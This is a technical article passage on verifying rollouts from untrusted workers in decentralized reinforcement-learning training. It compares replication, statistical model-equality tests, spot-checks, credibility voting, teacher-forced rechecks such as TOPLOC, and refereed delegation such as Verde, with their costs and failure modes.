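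The coordinator can avoid part of this trade-off by assigning the seed for each fresh sample. The sample won't match any other worker's rollout, but a checker can later use Token-DiFR to check any sample it chooses. Without assigned seeds, the coordinator can only compare how often each worker produces each kind of result.

### Comparing pass rates

The simplest such comparison is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose two workers have true pass rates of *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>. The coordinator wants to flag honest pairs only 5% of the time and detect a real difference 80% of the time. The number of rollouts it needs from each worker is approximately

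*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))]<sup>2</sup> / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>,

where *p̄* is the average of the two rates. The last column of the table gives the approximate chance of detecting the difference with one GRPO group of 16 from each worker.

| True pass rates | Rollouts needed per worker | Chance of detection with 16 each |
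|---|---|---|
| 50% and 10% | 20 | 71% |
| 50% and 30% | 93 | 21% |
| 50% and 40% | 390 | 9% |
| 50% and 45% | 1,560 | 6% |

With groups of 8 rollouts, the chance of distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 30% one is only about 12%. A single group is therefore enough to detect a worker that hardly ever succeeds, but not one that runs a slightly worse model.

The coordinator can combine results from many prompts, as long as both workers receive the same prompts or a random selection. At grail's rate of 128 rollouts per GPU every six minutes, however, a worker needs over an hour to produce 1,560 rollouts, and by then the trainer may have used most of them. In a network of 1,000 honest workers, a 5% false-alarm rate means about 50 false alarms in every round of tests. If the rate is cut to 0.1%, the coordinator needs about 3,400 rollouts from each worker to tell 50% from 45%.

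Compression may change the pass rate by much less than five percentage points. Cai and colleagues compared full models with 8-bit versions on standard tests. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model solved 88.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, and its 8-bit version solved 87.5%. By the formula above, detecting this difference would take about 22,000 rollouts per worker. A smaller Llama model fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on harder problems when compressed, and detecting that drop would take about 850 rollouts per worker.

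### Comparing the text of fresh samples

A test that uses the text as well as the outcome needs fewer rollouts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one for customers who want to know whether a company is serving the model it advertises. A coordinator could use it to compare a worker with a trusted copy of the model or with the other workers:

1. Collect several answers to each of the same prompts from both sources.
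2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token.
3. Add the average count for pairs within the first source to the average for pairs within the second, and subtract twice the average for pairs that combine the two.
4. Mix up the answers at random between the sources, recompute the figure many times, and see how often it is as large as the original.

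Suppose two answers from the same source share 12 positions on average, and two from different sources share 10. The test statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. If fewer than 5% of the random mixtures give 4 or more, the test reports a difference between the sources. Two answers from the same source don't have to match, because the test compares only averages.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of 10 answers per prompt, about the size of a GRPO group, and at most 50 tokens per answer. Their test detected compression and hidden watermarks with a median probability of 77.4%. It also detected further training more than half the time after only 42 updates, so it might catch a worker whose checkpoint is dozens of updates old. The test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services as different from the published model and cost less than a dollar per service.

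One simpler method, looking for identical answers, fails with small samples because they may contain no duplicates. Another, comparing only pass rates, can miss real differences in the text.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that takes only one answer per prompt from the worker and generates 100 with a trusted copy of the model. At each token in an answer, the trusted model ranks all possible tokens by probability, and the answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. The test then finds the position of the worker's score among the 100 reference scores. If the models are the same, every position is equally likely. Over 100 prompts, an excess of positions near the top, the bottom or the middle indicates a different model.

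This test uses 10,000 trusted answers to check 100 from the worker. It detected 4-bit versions of three models better than the other tests in most cases, but neither it nor the test by Gao and colleagues reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral models. It was also less sensitive to formatting than Gao and colleagues' test. In one trial, a service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted the text by one character. Gao and colleagues' test flagged the service every time, but only 21% of the time after Zhu and colleagues restored the space.

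Cai and colleagues got weaker results with the test by Gao and colleagues. It detected 8-bit compression of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It worked better for larger models, but did no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from the compressed model. Cai and colleagues also trained a classifier on 10,000 texts per model version, but it could tell compressed models from original ones only 49–52% of the time. A coordinator therefore can't expect to tell whether an 8-bit model produced a single fresh rollout. Even a test of the whole sample may miss a worker that compresses its model for a fifth of its tasks.

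A worker can also cheat if the coordinator compares only the first 50 tokens of a long rollout. It can write those with the right model and the remaining thousands with one that needs less compute. Comparing more tokens may not help much, because independent answers soon have little in common at any given position.

For agents, the coordinator can compare which tool the model chooses in a given situation. *AgentProv* (2026) uses the same kind of test but counts two choices as similar only if both the situation and the tool are the same. There are far fewer possible tools than possible texts, so duplicates are common even in small samples. With enough samples, the test can detect any difference in how often two models choose each tool, but not differences in what they write.

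### Voting on the commonest answer

A coordinator might instead treat fresh samples as votes and keep only the rollouts that give the most common final answer, but this would discard many of the most useful ones. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, a second independent attempt will confirm a correct answer only 10% of the time, so a two-worker vote would discard 90% of the correct rollouts. On a problem the model solves 90% of the time, the vote would discard only 10% of them, so training would shift towards problems the model can already solve.

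GRPO gives rare successes the most weight. If 1 attempt in 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87, while each wrong attempt gets −0.26. If several of the other 15 attempts share the same wrong answer, voting would keep those attempts and discard the correct one.

Even when the most common answer is right, a vote that keeps only the rollouts with that answer would leave GRPO nothing to learn from, because they would all have the same reward, ignoring any length penalty. A coordinator should therefore not treat disagreement between fresh samples as an error.

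### Flagging workers instead of rollouts

Fresh samples are better suited to judging a worker's whole record. Fishtest, the volunteer computing project for the chess program Stockfish, uses them this way. Its workers play games between two versions of the program to test whether a change made it stronger. The games differ, so the server has no matching results to compare.

Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that the project groups games in pairs, which gives five possible outcomes from two losses to two wins. It assumes that these outcomes have the same probabilities on every worker, and uses a chi-squared test to find workers that deviate. The test compares the number of times each outcome occurred, *O*, with the number expected, *E*:

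χ<sup>2</sup> = Σ (*O* − *E*)<sup>2</sup> / *E*.

Suppose that, based on the results of all workers, we expect 200 pairs to produce the five outcomes 10, 50, 80, 50 and 10 times. Only one honest worker in 20 would have a χ<sup>2</sup> above 9.5. A worker that reports 14, 60, 76, 42 and 8 has a χ<sup>2</sup> of 5.5, which is within the normal range. A worker that reports 20, 70, 70, 34 and 6 has a χ<sup>2</sup> of 26, which chance alone would almost never produce.

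According to Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*, the Fishtest server displays each worker's deviation in green, yellow or red. It doesn't reject a worker for one unusual result, and only regular large deviations may be a cause for concern. Differences in hardware can also affect honest workers' results. When Fishtest compares the current version of Stockfish with a much older one, the measured gain depends on the volunteers' types of processor.

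A reinforcement learning coordinator could apply the same test to rewards, answer lengths or tool choices if it assigns prompts at random. The test would eventually detect a worker that often runs a much weaker model. It would miss a saboteur that places poison in otherwise ordinary answers, because the saboteur's rewards and answer lengths could be the same as other workers'.

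## What repetition costs and how to spend less

The redundancy factor is the total computation the workers spend, divided by the computation needed to do each task once. With two replicas, and a third if they disagree, the factor is

2 + 2*f*(1 − *f*),

where *f* is the share of replicas that are wrong and all wrong results for a task are identical. If 5% of replicas are wrong, the factor is 2.095. If 20% are wrong, it is 2.32.

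Making honest replicas match takes extra computing time. SGLang's batch-invariant kernels take about 1.34 times as long as standard ones, so two replicas use 2 × 1.34, or about 2.7, times as much computing time as one ordinary rollout. A network of 1,000 workers would then deliver as many accepted rollouts as about 370 unchecked workers. Rollouts took about four-fifths of INTELLECT-2's computation, so replicating them this way would have multiplied the total by about 2.4.

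A coordinator that keeps the standard kernels needs extra replicas instead. If a share *h* of honest replicas return the same text and all the others differ, the coordinator needs 2/*h* replicas on average to find two that match. That average exceeds 2.7, the break-even point with the slower kernels, when *h* is below about 75%. On mixed hardware, *h* is that low for all but very short rollouts, so the slower kernels usually take less compute.

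*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) discusses duplication in another kind of distributed training, where each worker holds a few of the model's layers and passes its output to the next worker. Under an earlier proposal by Lu and colleagues, half the workers in a network of 320 would repeat the work of the other half, which would expose every false result but halve the training speed. SENTINEL avoids this duplication by using trusted machines that keep a running average of the values workers pass along and flag large deviations from it. In one test, it missed about one attacker in eight, and 8% of the workers it flagged were honest.

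How much repetition costs a project depends partly on who pays for the computing. Anderson estimated that a typical volunteer project cost about $100,000 a year to run, while renting the same capacity from Amazon would have cost $42 million. Volunteers pay for their own machines and electricity, so running every job twice adds little to the project's bill. But workers on a network such as grail expect payment for their valid rollouts, including the copies.

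### Waiting for the second result

The coordinator can't compare two results until the slower worker has finished. If each worker finishes within ten minutes 90% of the time, both do so only 81% of the time. If the results disagree, the coordinator has to wait for at least one more full generation, unless it sent out a spare replica at the start.

GRPO makes these delays more common because it scores each attempt against its whole group. If 5% of replicas are wrong, 9.5% of tasks need a tie-breaker, and about 80% of groups of 16 contain at least one such task. Even if only 1% of replicas are wrong, 27% of groups contain one.

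These groups have to finish quickly or they delay training. Jaghouar and colleagues report that in the INTELLECT-2 run with shorter answers, the first results arrived about 10 minutes after the new checkpoint reached the workers, and a full batch was ready after 22 minutes. Each training step also took about 22 minutes, so the trainer's GPUs were rarely idle. A tie-breaker for a rollout that arrived late in this period could have delayed the next step by ten minutes or more. The assigned worker might also have already replaced the old checkpoint and had to download it again, and the relay servers kept only the last five versions. On grail, a tie-breaker can easily run past the end of a six-minute window.

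The coordinator could avoid the wait by requesting more rollouts than it needs and dropping any without a match. But long rollouts are the most likely to diverge, so this would leave the trainer with too many short ones.

### Stopping when the lead is large enough

A fixed majority vote uses the same number of replicas whether the workers agree or not. Brun, Bang and colleagues, in *Self-Adapting Reliability in Distributed Software Systems*, propose a method called iterative redundancy that adds replicas only where results conflict:

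1. The coordinator chooses a required lead *d* and sends out *d* replicas.
2. If all the results agree, it accepts them.
3. If not, it calculates how far the most common result is ahead of the others. It then sends out just enough replicas to bring the lead up to *d*, assuming they all support that result.
4. It repeats step 3 until the lead reaches *d*.

For example, if the required lead is 4 and the vote is three to one, the lead is 2, so the coordinator sends out two more replicas.

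Only the lead matters, because opposing votes cancel out. If each replica is right with probability *r* and there are only two possible results, the leading result is right with probability

*r<sup>d</sup>* / (*r<sup>d</sup>* + (1 − *r*)<sup>*d*</sup>).

A vote of ten to six is as convincing as one of four to none. The average number of replicas is slightly below *d*/(2*r* − 1).

In one example, each computer is right 70% of the time, and a fixed majority vote needs 19 replicas to get about 97% of tasks right. Stopping as soon as ten results match reduces the average to 14.2, and iterative redundancy reduces it to 9.4. The savings are smaller when most workers are reliable. If 95% of replicas are right, iterative redundancy that stops when one answer leads by three takes 3.3 replicas on average and leaves 0.015% of accepted results wrong. Stopping when three results match takes 3.2 replicas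 on average and leaves 0.12% wrong.

Brun and colleagues also tested the method on a BOINC system with 200 computers around the world, which they had set to return wrong answers 30% of the time. The method again gave the most reliable results for the same amount of computing.

The main drawback is delay. In simulations, tasks took 1.4–2.8 times as long as when the coordinator sent out all the replicas at once, and the number of rounds has no upper limit. Brun and colleagues consider this acceptable because workers can do other tasks in the meantime. That is true of most BOINC projects, but rollouts go out of date while they wait. A reinforcement learning coordinator would also need to cap the number of replicas, since honest workers that keep returning different texts may never produce a leader.

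Brun and colleagues prove that no other method achieves the same reliability with fewer replicas when the coordinator can't tell reliable workers from unreliable ones. A coordinator that keeps records of its workers may need fewer replicas.

### Fewer copies for proven workers

BOINC's adaptive replication replicates a worker's tasks less often as its record of validated results grows. Anderson describes the procedure:

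1. For each combination of computer and program version, the server counts the consecutive jobs that it has validated by replication. Call this count *N*.
2. Until *N* passes a threshold, the server replicates every job it sends to that computer.
3. After that, it replicates only a random selection. The probability of replication falls towards zero as *N* grows.
4. If a result fails validation, the run of consecutive jobs ends and the count starts again.

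The server keeps a separate count for each program version because some computers are reliable on their CPU but not on their GPU. A rollout network could likewise start a new count whenever a worker changes its GPU or software.

According to Anderson, this brings the redundancy factor close to 1. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the server replicates later jobs with probability 10/*N*. The count *N* grows only when the server replicates a job, so for a computer that never fails, the server replicates about 140 of the first 1,000 jobs (a factor of 1.14) and about 450 of the first 10,000 (a factor of 1.045). The method saves almost nothing on a computer that leaves after 20 jobs.

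Rounding errors can cancel much of the saving. If an honest worker fails 1% of its comparisons because a token flipped, its count keeps returning to zero, and under the same rule the factor settles at about 1.1. If it fails 10%, the factor is about 1.8, not counting tie-breakers. Adaptive replication therefore works best with kernels that make honest workers match nearly every time. A dishonest worker can also build up a good record and then use it to cheat.

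### Spot-checks

Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* describes a check that takes less computation and needs no vote. The coordinator checks a random fraction *q* of each worker's results, for example by including tasks with known answers. If it finds a wrong result, it discards everything the worker has submitted, has other workers redo those tasks, and bans the worker.

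If a fraction *q* of all tasks are checks, only 1 − *q* of the work is useful, so the redundancy factor is 1/(1 − *q*). If 10% of tasks are checks, the factor is 1.11.

A saboteur has to decide how often to cheat. If it returns *n* results and a share *s* of them are false, it passes every check with probability (1 − *qs*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or approximately *e*<sup>−*qns*</sup>. Cheating more often does more damage but makes the saboteur more likely to be caught before the coordinator accepts its results. The expected damage, *s* × *e*<sup>−*qns*</sup>, is greatest when *s* = 1/(*qn*). If a share *f* of workers are saboteurs, the share of accepted results that are wrong is therefore at most about

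(1/(*qne*)) × *f*/(1 − *f*), where *e* ≈ 2.718.

If 20% of workers are saboteurs and each worker returns 50 results, spot-checking 10% of the results keeps the share of accepted results that are wrong to at most 1.8%. Voting with two replicas and a tie-breaker would let through 10% and take more than twice as much computation. Voting does better when only 1% of workers are saboteurs, with an error rate of 0.03% compared with at most 0.07% for spot-checks. Sarmenta recommends spot-checks over voting when an error rate of around 1% is acceptable and more than about 5% of workers may be dishonest.

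These results depend on saboteurs staying banned. If a saboteur can return under a new name after every *l* results, the limit rises to about *f*/(*ql*). With *l* = 10 in the example above, the limit is 20%, the same as with no checks.

The coordinator must also catch the saboteur before the trainer uses its results. Other workers can redo a discarded task, but the trainer can't remove a false rollout's influence on the weights without going back to an earlier checkpoint. So only rollouts that the trainer hasn't used yet should count towards *n*. One GPU on grail delivers about 128 rollouts per window, which gives a limit of 0.7% if 20% of workers are saboteurs and the coordinator checks 10% of rollouts. Dolatabadi and colleagues rejected random checks for their kind of training because some attacks did serious damage within a few steps.

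### Accepting results by credibility

Sarmenta's third method combines votes with spot-checks. The coordinator estimates each result's credibility, or probability of being correct, from the number of matching results and the number of spot-checks passed by the workers that returned them. It keeps sending out copies of the task and checking workers until a result's credibility reaches a chosen threshold, then accepts that result. With a threshold of 99.9%, no more than 0.1% of accepted results should be wrong on average.

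By the reasoning used for spot-checks, a worker that has passed *k* checks returns a wrong result with probability at most *f*/((1 − *f*)*ke*). The table gives the probability that an accepted result is wrong, assuming that 20% of workers are saboteurs and that they all return the same wrong result for a task.

| Checks each worker has passed | One result | Two matching results | Three matching results |
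|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 0.035% | 0.0007% |
| 50 | 0.18% | 0.0003% | under 0.000001% |

To achieve an error rate of one in 1,000, the coordinator needs five matching results from new workers, but only two from workers that have each passed five checks. It can accept a result from a worker that has passed 92 checks without a replica.

Sarmenta simulated 200 workers completing ten batches of 10,000 tasks each, and repeated every simulation 100 times. When 20% of the workers were saboteurs, credibility kept the error rate down to one in a million with about three times the computation of an unchecked system. Extending the trend from smaller quorums, Sarmenta estimated that majority voting would have needed more than 32 times the computation of an unchecked system. The voting formula supports this estimate, giving a quorum of 26 and about 32.5 replicas per task.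 By Brun and colleagues' formula, iterative redundancy would need a lead of 10 and about 17 replicas per task. Smarter vote counting therefore roughly halves the computation that majority voting needs, and keeping records of the workers cuts it to about a tenth.

The figure of three depends on the coordinator banning the workers it catches. In another version, Sarmenta used the votes as checks and reached the same error rate with slightly over 2.5 times the computation, even without a ban. Both versions need workers to keep the same identity long enough to build up a record. Brun and colleagues object that a worker with a bad record can change its identity, so they designed iterative redundancy to work without records.

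A coordinator concerned mainly about accidental faults could accept a higher error rate. At a rate of one in 1,000, about four false rollouts would enter each of INTELLECT-2's batches of 4,096.

### Checking the text instead of generating it again

A teacher-forced recheck takes less GPU time than a second rollout because the checker already has the finished text. Generating 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 passes, one after another, and the GPU reads the model's weights from memory for each pass. The recheck reads the weights once and applies them to many tokens together, which uses the GPU much more efficiently.

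Karvonen and colleagues say rechecking a rollout is typically three to five times faster than generating it. Rechecking every rollout would then take between a fifth and a third as much compute as generating it, a redundancy factor of 1.2–1.33. Rechecking a random 10% would add only 2–3%. Jaghouar and colleagues put the speed advantage at up to 100 times. The estimates probably vary so widely because the advantage depends on how efficiently the worker generates text. A GPU that serves a single request spends most of its time reading weights, while one that serves hundreds uses each reading for all of them.

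INTELLECT-2 used a recheck called TOPLOC, which works as follows:

1. As the worker generates text, it records the model's final internal values, known as activations. For every 32 tokens, it compresses the positions and sizes of the 128 largest values into a fingerprint of 258 bytes.
2. The worker uploads the fingerprints with the rollout. They take up about 80 kilobytes for 10,000 tokens.
3. A trusted validator runs the text through its own copy of the model in one pass and recomputes the activations.
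4. The validator compares them with the fingerprints, allowing for small rounding differences.

This suited INTELLECT-2, whose volunteers had a mix of hardware. The fingerprints work across different types of GPU and different ways of dividing the model among them, so the coordinator needed neither repeatable kernels nor groups of matching workers. Recording the fingerprints slowed workers by about 1%. Validators checked random subsets of the rollouts, usually within a minute, and workers could not tell which rollouts would be checked.

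According to Miahi and Belilovsky, grail's validators also compare fingerprints of the model's internal values. A check that needs only one worker's result fits grail's six-minute windows better than a vote, which can't start until a second worker has finished.

Jaghouar and colleagues report that TOPLOC reliably detects compressed models, but Karvonen and colleagues object that its single threshold for all models misses small changes such as compression. A coordinator should therefore test the threshold on the compressed versions that workers are most likely to use.

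The validators in this system must be machines the coordinator trusts, and they need enough memory for the whole model. Training may already include some of the validators' work. INTELLECT-2's trainer ran every rollout it used through the model to compute the probability of each token, because the probabilities from the workers' software were not stable enough. A coordinator could look for suspicious tokens in the same pass. However, the trainer's checkpoint is newer than the one the worker used, so even an honest worker's rollout would not match perfectly.

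*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has other workers do the recheck and splits the model's layers among groups of them. In each group, one worker generates and several others check its output in a single pass. Each checker commits to its values before it learns which ones it must reveal, so it can't skip the work and approve the result. A majority of the checkers decides, and a worker whose output they reject can appeal to a larger group. The method still uses a quorum, but the workers repeat only the check and not the generation.

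Wang and colleagues put the overhead of checking at about 1% of generation. Their general formula for this overhead divides the prompt length by the combined length of the prompt and answer. Their own test used a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer, for which the formula gives 80%, so the 1% can't come from the formula. In that test, checking took 33 milliseconds, about 2.6% of the 1,278 milliseconds that generation took. Several checkers working in parallel add little time, but each adds computation. Three would bring the overhead to about 8%, still far less than a second rollout would add.

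The comparison also worked on very different machines. When an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090 ran the same model, 1,240 of 3,584 internal values matched exactly. When one of them ran a compressed version, only 29 did.

### What a recheck can miss

Like the records in Activation-DiFR, TOPLOC's fingerprints show that the right model processed the text, not that it wrote the text.

INTELLECT-2's validators therefore also checked the probability the right model gave to each token. In a genuine rollout, most are close to 1. If a smaller model wrote the text, a second cluster appears near 0. The validators also rejected any rollout that ended before the length limit unless the right model had given the end marker a probability of more than 10%. This stopped workers from cutting answers short to save computing, though a genuine rollout will occasionally end with an unlikely end marker by chance.

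These tests still allow a worker to generate several genuine attempts and choose which to submit, unless the coordinator assigns the sampling seed and checks the tokens with Token-DiFR. The extra computing would deter a worker trying to save effort, but not a saboteur.

A recheck also can't detect an invented tool response, because the model's later tokens and activations will be consistent with it. It doesn't check the rewards either, and INTELLECT-2's workers ran the programming tests themselves.

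A validator has to run the environment again to check tool responses and test scores. It can start a fresh copy, repeat the agent's recorded actions and compare the responses. It doesn't need to generate text, but while it can process recorded tokens all at once, it has to repeat the actions in order because each one depends on the state left by earlier ones. If an agent runs a one-minute test suite 40 times, the replay takes 40 minutes.

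### When a second copy is worth the cost

Repetition is still worthwhile when the environment takes up most of the computing time. A program that compiles code, runs tests or simulates a physical process usually can't be rechecked in a single pass, so checking it takes about as long as running it. The coordinator can have a second worker replay the recorded actions and use the single-pass recheck for the model's text. Replay requires the environment to respond the same way each time, so it suits seeded simulators and sealed software tests better than live websites.

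A second copy also takes little more computing than a recheck when the model reads far more than it writes. If generating a token takes four times as much computing as reading one, an agent that reads 20,000 tokens of documents and writes 500 uses 22,000 units, and a recheck uses 20,500, only 7% less. If the workers' results can match bit for bit, the coordinator may as well have another worker repeat the task. The coordinator then doesn't need a trusted machine that can hold the model, and if the workers share a sampling seed, the repetition also checks how the model chose its tokens.

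For other tasks, the coordinator can repeat work only for workers with no record or for new combinations of GPU and software. A few dozen copied tasks would show whether a new worker's setup agrees with the rest of the network, and would take little compute compared with the thousands of rollouts the worker might later produce.

Routine repetition is hardest to justify for long mathematical answers. The model writes thousands of tokens from a short prompt, so rechecking an answer instead of repeating the task saves the most computing, and a program can recompute the reward quickly. If the coordinator has a trusted copy of the model, it should assign the sampling seeds and recheck a random selection of these rollouts, so the other workers can produce new ones.

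## Settling a disagreement with one honest worker

If two workers are told to use the same checkpoint, prompt tokens, sampling seed and repeatable kernels but return different rollouts, at least one of them made a mistake or cheated. The coordinator can send the task to a third worker and accept the majority result, or repeat the task on a machine it trusts. It can also use refereed delegation, in which the two workers show where their computations first differ and the coordinator redoes only that step.

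A third worker may agree with the wrong result. A trusted machine avoids this, but it must be able to run the whole model. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, object that a client with such a machine could have used it for the task in the first place. This objection matters less when disputes are rare. If 5% of replicas are wrong, the trusted machine has to repeat at most about one task in ten.

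Refereed delegation needs only a weak referee and one honest worker per task. If a share *f* of all workers are dishonest and the coordinator picks *k* workers at random, it accepts a wrong result only when all *k* are dishonest, which happens with probability *f<sup>k</sup>*. The table compares this probability with that of a vote accepting a wrong result, assuming dishonest workers all return the same false result.

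| Dishonest workers (*f*) | Two replicas and a tie-breaker | Two replicas and a referee | Three replicas and a referee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 10% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 65% | 36% | 22% |

With a referee, adding replicas helps even when most workers are dishonest. With a vote, it makes matters worse.

### Finding the first different step

In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) developed the method for a client who has a weak computer and hires several powerful servers. If two servers start a program in the same state and finish with different results, their states must match before some step and differ after it. The client can find that step by comparing hashes of their states. Nobody can feasibly find two states with the same hash, so a server that sends a hash can't later claim a different state.

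For a program with a million steps, the search works as follows:

1. The client asks both servers for the hash of their state after step 500,000.
2. If the hashes match, the first difference is in the second half of the program. If not, it is in the first half.
3. The client halves the remaining range and asks again. After 20 rounds, only one step is left.
4. The client redoes that step. The servers agree on the state before it, so at most one of their results can be right.

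Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud servers. Their later paper, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a version that needs only one round of messages but works for a narrower class of problems.

### Verde's two searches

The original method is impractical for training language models because a model's state takes up many gigabytes during training and a GPU performs many operations at once. Gensyn's Verde first finds the training step where two workers diverged, then the operation within that step.

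Hashing the state after every training step would be slow. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it takes about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 processor. Each worker therefore saves only *N* checkpoints during the run. The referee compares their hashes and finds the first interval that ends in different states. Both workers then repeat that interval, saving *N* checkpoints within it, and continue until the interval is a single step. In a run of 8,000 steps with *N* = 20, the intervals are 400 steps long, then 20, then 1. The share of the work that each worker repeats is

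1/*N* + 1/*N*<sup>2</sup> + 1/*N*<sup>3</sup> + … = 1/(*N* − 1).

This is under 6% with 20 checkpoints per level and under 1.1% with 100, but more checkpoints need more storage. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the weights take up a few hundred gigabytes with 20 checkpoints and a few terabytes with 100.

For the second search, both workers list the operations in the disputed step, such as matrix multiplications, and hash each one together with its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation whose hashes differ and asks both workers for the details. There are three possibilities:

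- **The workers list different operations.** The referee checks which one belongs to the model.
- **The inputs differ.** If the input is a weight, each worker must prove that it comes from the checkpoint they both started with. If it comes from an earlier operation, the referee looks up that operation's output, on which the workers agree.
- **The inputs match but the outputs differ.** The referee redoes the operation.

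The proof in the second case uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one is left. To prove that one of 4,096 items belongs to the tree, a worker needs to send only 12 hashes.

Only the third case requires the referee to run part of the model. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the whole model. At least two workers still have to do the task, and they must use RepOps, Gensyn's library of repeatable operations.

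### Applying the method to a rollout

Arun and colleagues describe the searches for training and say the searches also apply to running a trained model. This example applies their general method to a rollout, with invented numbers. Workers A and B each return 10,000 tokens from a model with 8 billion parameters. A is honest, but B used weights compressed to 4 bits. Their texts first differ at token 3,412.

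1. The coordinator finds the first different token by comparing the texts. It needs no saved checkpoints, because the weights don't change during a rollout.
2. Each worker runs the prompt and the 3,411 shared tokens through the model in a single pass and hashes every operation. With 5,000 operations and 32 bytes per hash, each worker sends about 160 kilobytes.
3. The coordinator finds the first operation whose hashes differ. Here it is the first multiplication that uses B's compressed weights.
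4. The coordinator asks both workers to prove that their weights belong to the checkpoint. Only A can do so, and B loses.

B could run the correct model during the dispute, but that model produces A's token. To defend its own token, B would have to report a false result for some operation. If the false result is in the last operation, which picks the token, the coordinator can repeat the draw from the logits and the sampling seed. If it is in a matrix multiplication, the coordinator can recompute a single wrong entry, which may be a sum of only 4,096 products.

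The pass has to include the earlier tokens because the model computes the next token from its intermediate results for them. B's intermediate results were wrong from the first token, even though its text was right for another 3,410 tokens. The kernels must also give the same bits when processing a whole text at once as when processing one token at a time, as Detent's did in its tests.

If the coordinator has a machine that can hold the model, it can skip the second search and run the pass itself. Most reinforcement learning coordinators have such a machine because they train the model. The full method is more useful when the referee is much weaker. Gensyn's *Verde* suggests using a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) or a jury of other workers as the referee. Arun and colleagues note that the Ethereum blockchain has no built-in support for floating-point numbers, so a referee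 there would need extra software.

Gensyn already uses Verde in Judge, a product in which models make judgements for a prediction market. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* also describes replacing the second rollout with a teacher-forced recheck. A dispute then begins only if the recheck finds a token that the model would not have chosen.

### When both workers are dishonest

If both workers return the same false rollout, or make the same mistake because of a shared bug, there is no dispute and the referee never acts. Arun and colleagues also warn about workers that rely on the same data centre.

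If two dishonest workers return different rollouts, the referee catches only one of them. Suppose B cheats from token 3,412 onwards and a saboteur changes token 9,000. The saboteur wins the dispute because its text is still correct where B's goes wrong. The coordinator then accepts a poisoned rollout, although it has proof that B cheated. A trusted machine that rechecked the winner's whole text would find the change.

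An honest worker can also lose by going offline before it answers the referee. The coordinator needs deadlines because a cheating worker could otherwise avoid losing by never replying. The coordinator can leave the disputed group out of the current training batch and use the verdict only to decide who gets paid or banned, so the trainer doesn't have to wait.

### When the environment cannot be repeated

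In an agent task, the first difference may be in a tool's response. The referee then has to restore the environment to its state before the command and rerun the command. As with any replay, this requires a seeded simulator or a sealed copy of the software. Restoring a simulation might take longer than running one pass of a language model, so the referee may need more computing than Verde's figures suggest.

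If the tool was a live website, both responses may have been genuine. Repeating the request won't show which worker lied, and a rule that one side must lose could punish an honest worker. The coordinator should treat such a dispute as unresolved, or have all workers use responses that a trusted server recorded.

### When honest workers do not match exactly

Refereed delegation also treats a rounding difference as a fault. Two honest workers with ordinary kernels would enter a dispute, and the referee would rule against whichever one rounded differently from the referee's own software.

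Requiring results to match exactly can make computation much slower. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used a newer version of RepOps to train a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 48 GPUs. Anyone can replay one of its training steps on a single device, including a CPU or an Apple GPU, and get the same bits. Training was about five times slower than with optimised standard software. With BF16 numbers instead of 8-bit integers, it was 12.2 times slower on one eight-GPU machine. These figures are for training, so they don't directly show how much slower rollouts would be. In the earlier tests by Arun and colleagues, generating text with an 8-billion-parameter model took 98% longer.

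Workers can also get exact matches by using integer arithmetic, because the order in which integers are added does not affect their sum. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical logits from a language model on ARM and x86 processors.

The referee can also simulate the worker's GPU. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) works out how three generations of Nvidia tensor cores order and round their additions, and reproduces the results on a CPU. All 100,000 random test multiplications matched bit for bit. A referee with this software could check a matrix multiplication without making the workers use slower kernels. The software doesn't yet cover attention or whole models. It also wouldn't settle a dispute between a worker using an A100 and one using an H100, because the referee could find that both had computed the disputed operation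 correctly for their own GPUs.

### Logging the rounding decisions

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes an earlier approach in which two machines compute in a 64-bit format and round each intermediate result to 32 bits. This removes most differences between the machines, but two nearly equal values can still round differently if they fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If the target format had only whole numbers, for example, one machine might round 2.4999 down to 2 while the other rounded 2.5001 up to 3. The approach therefore lets the second machine copy the first one's rounding.

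The first machine therefore logs the direction in which it rounded each value, and the second machine follows the log only for values near a boundary between two rounded results. If the machines computed 1.9999 and 2.0001, both would round to 2, but copying the first machine's "up" would turn the second value into 3. The log marks values that are not near a boundary so that the second machine ignores the logged direction for them.

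The method gave identical models on three types of Nvidia GPU. Training took 1.2–1.4 times as long, and checking took 1.3–1.7 times as long. The log for a language model with 117 million parameters used about 18–20 megabytes per training step, although the second machine needed only about 20 of the recorded decisions. Arun and colleagues object to the size of the log and to the assumption that differences always stay within the extra digits. They say the tested model had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times its actual size, so the storage problem may be worse than they suggest.

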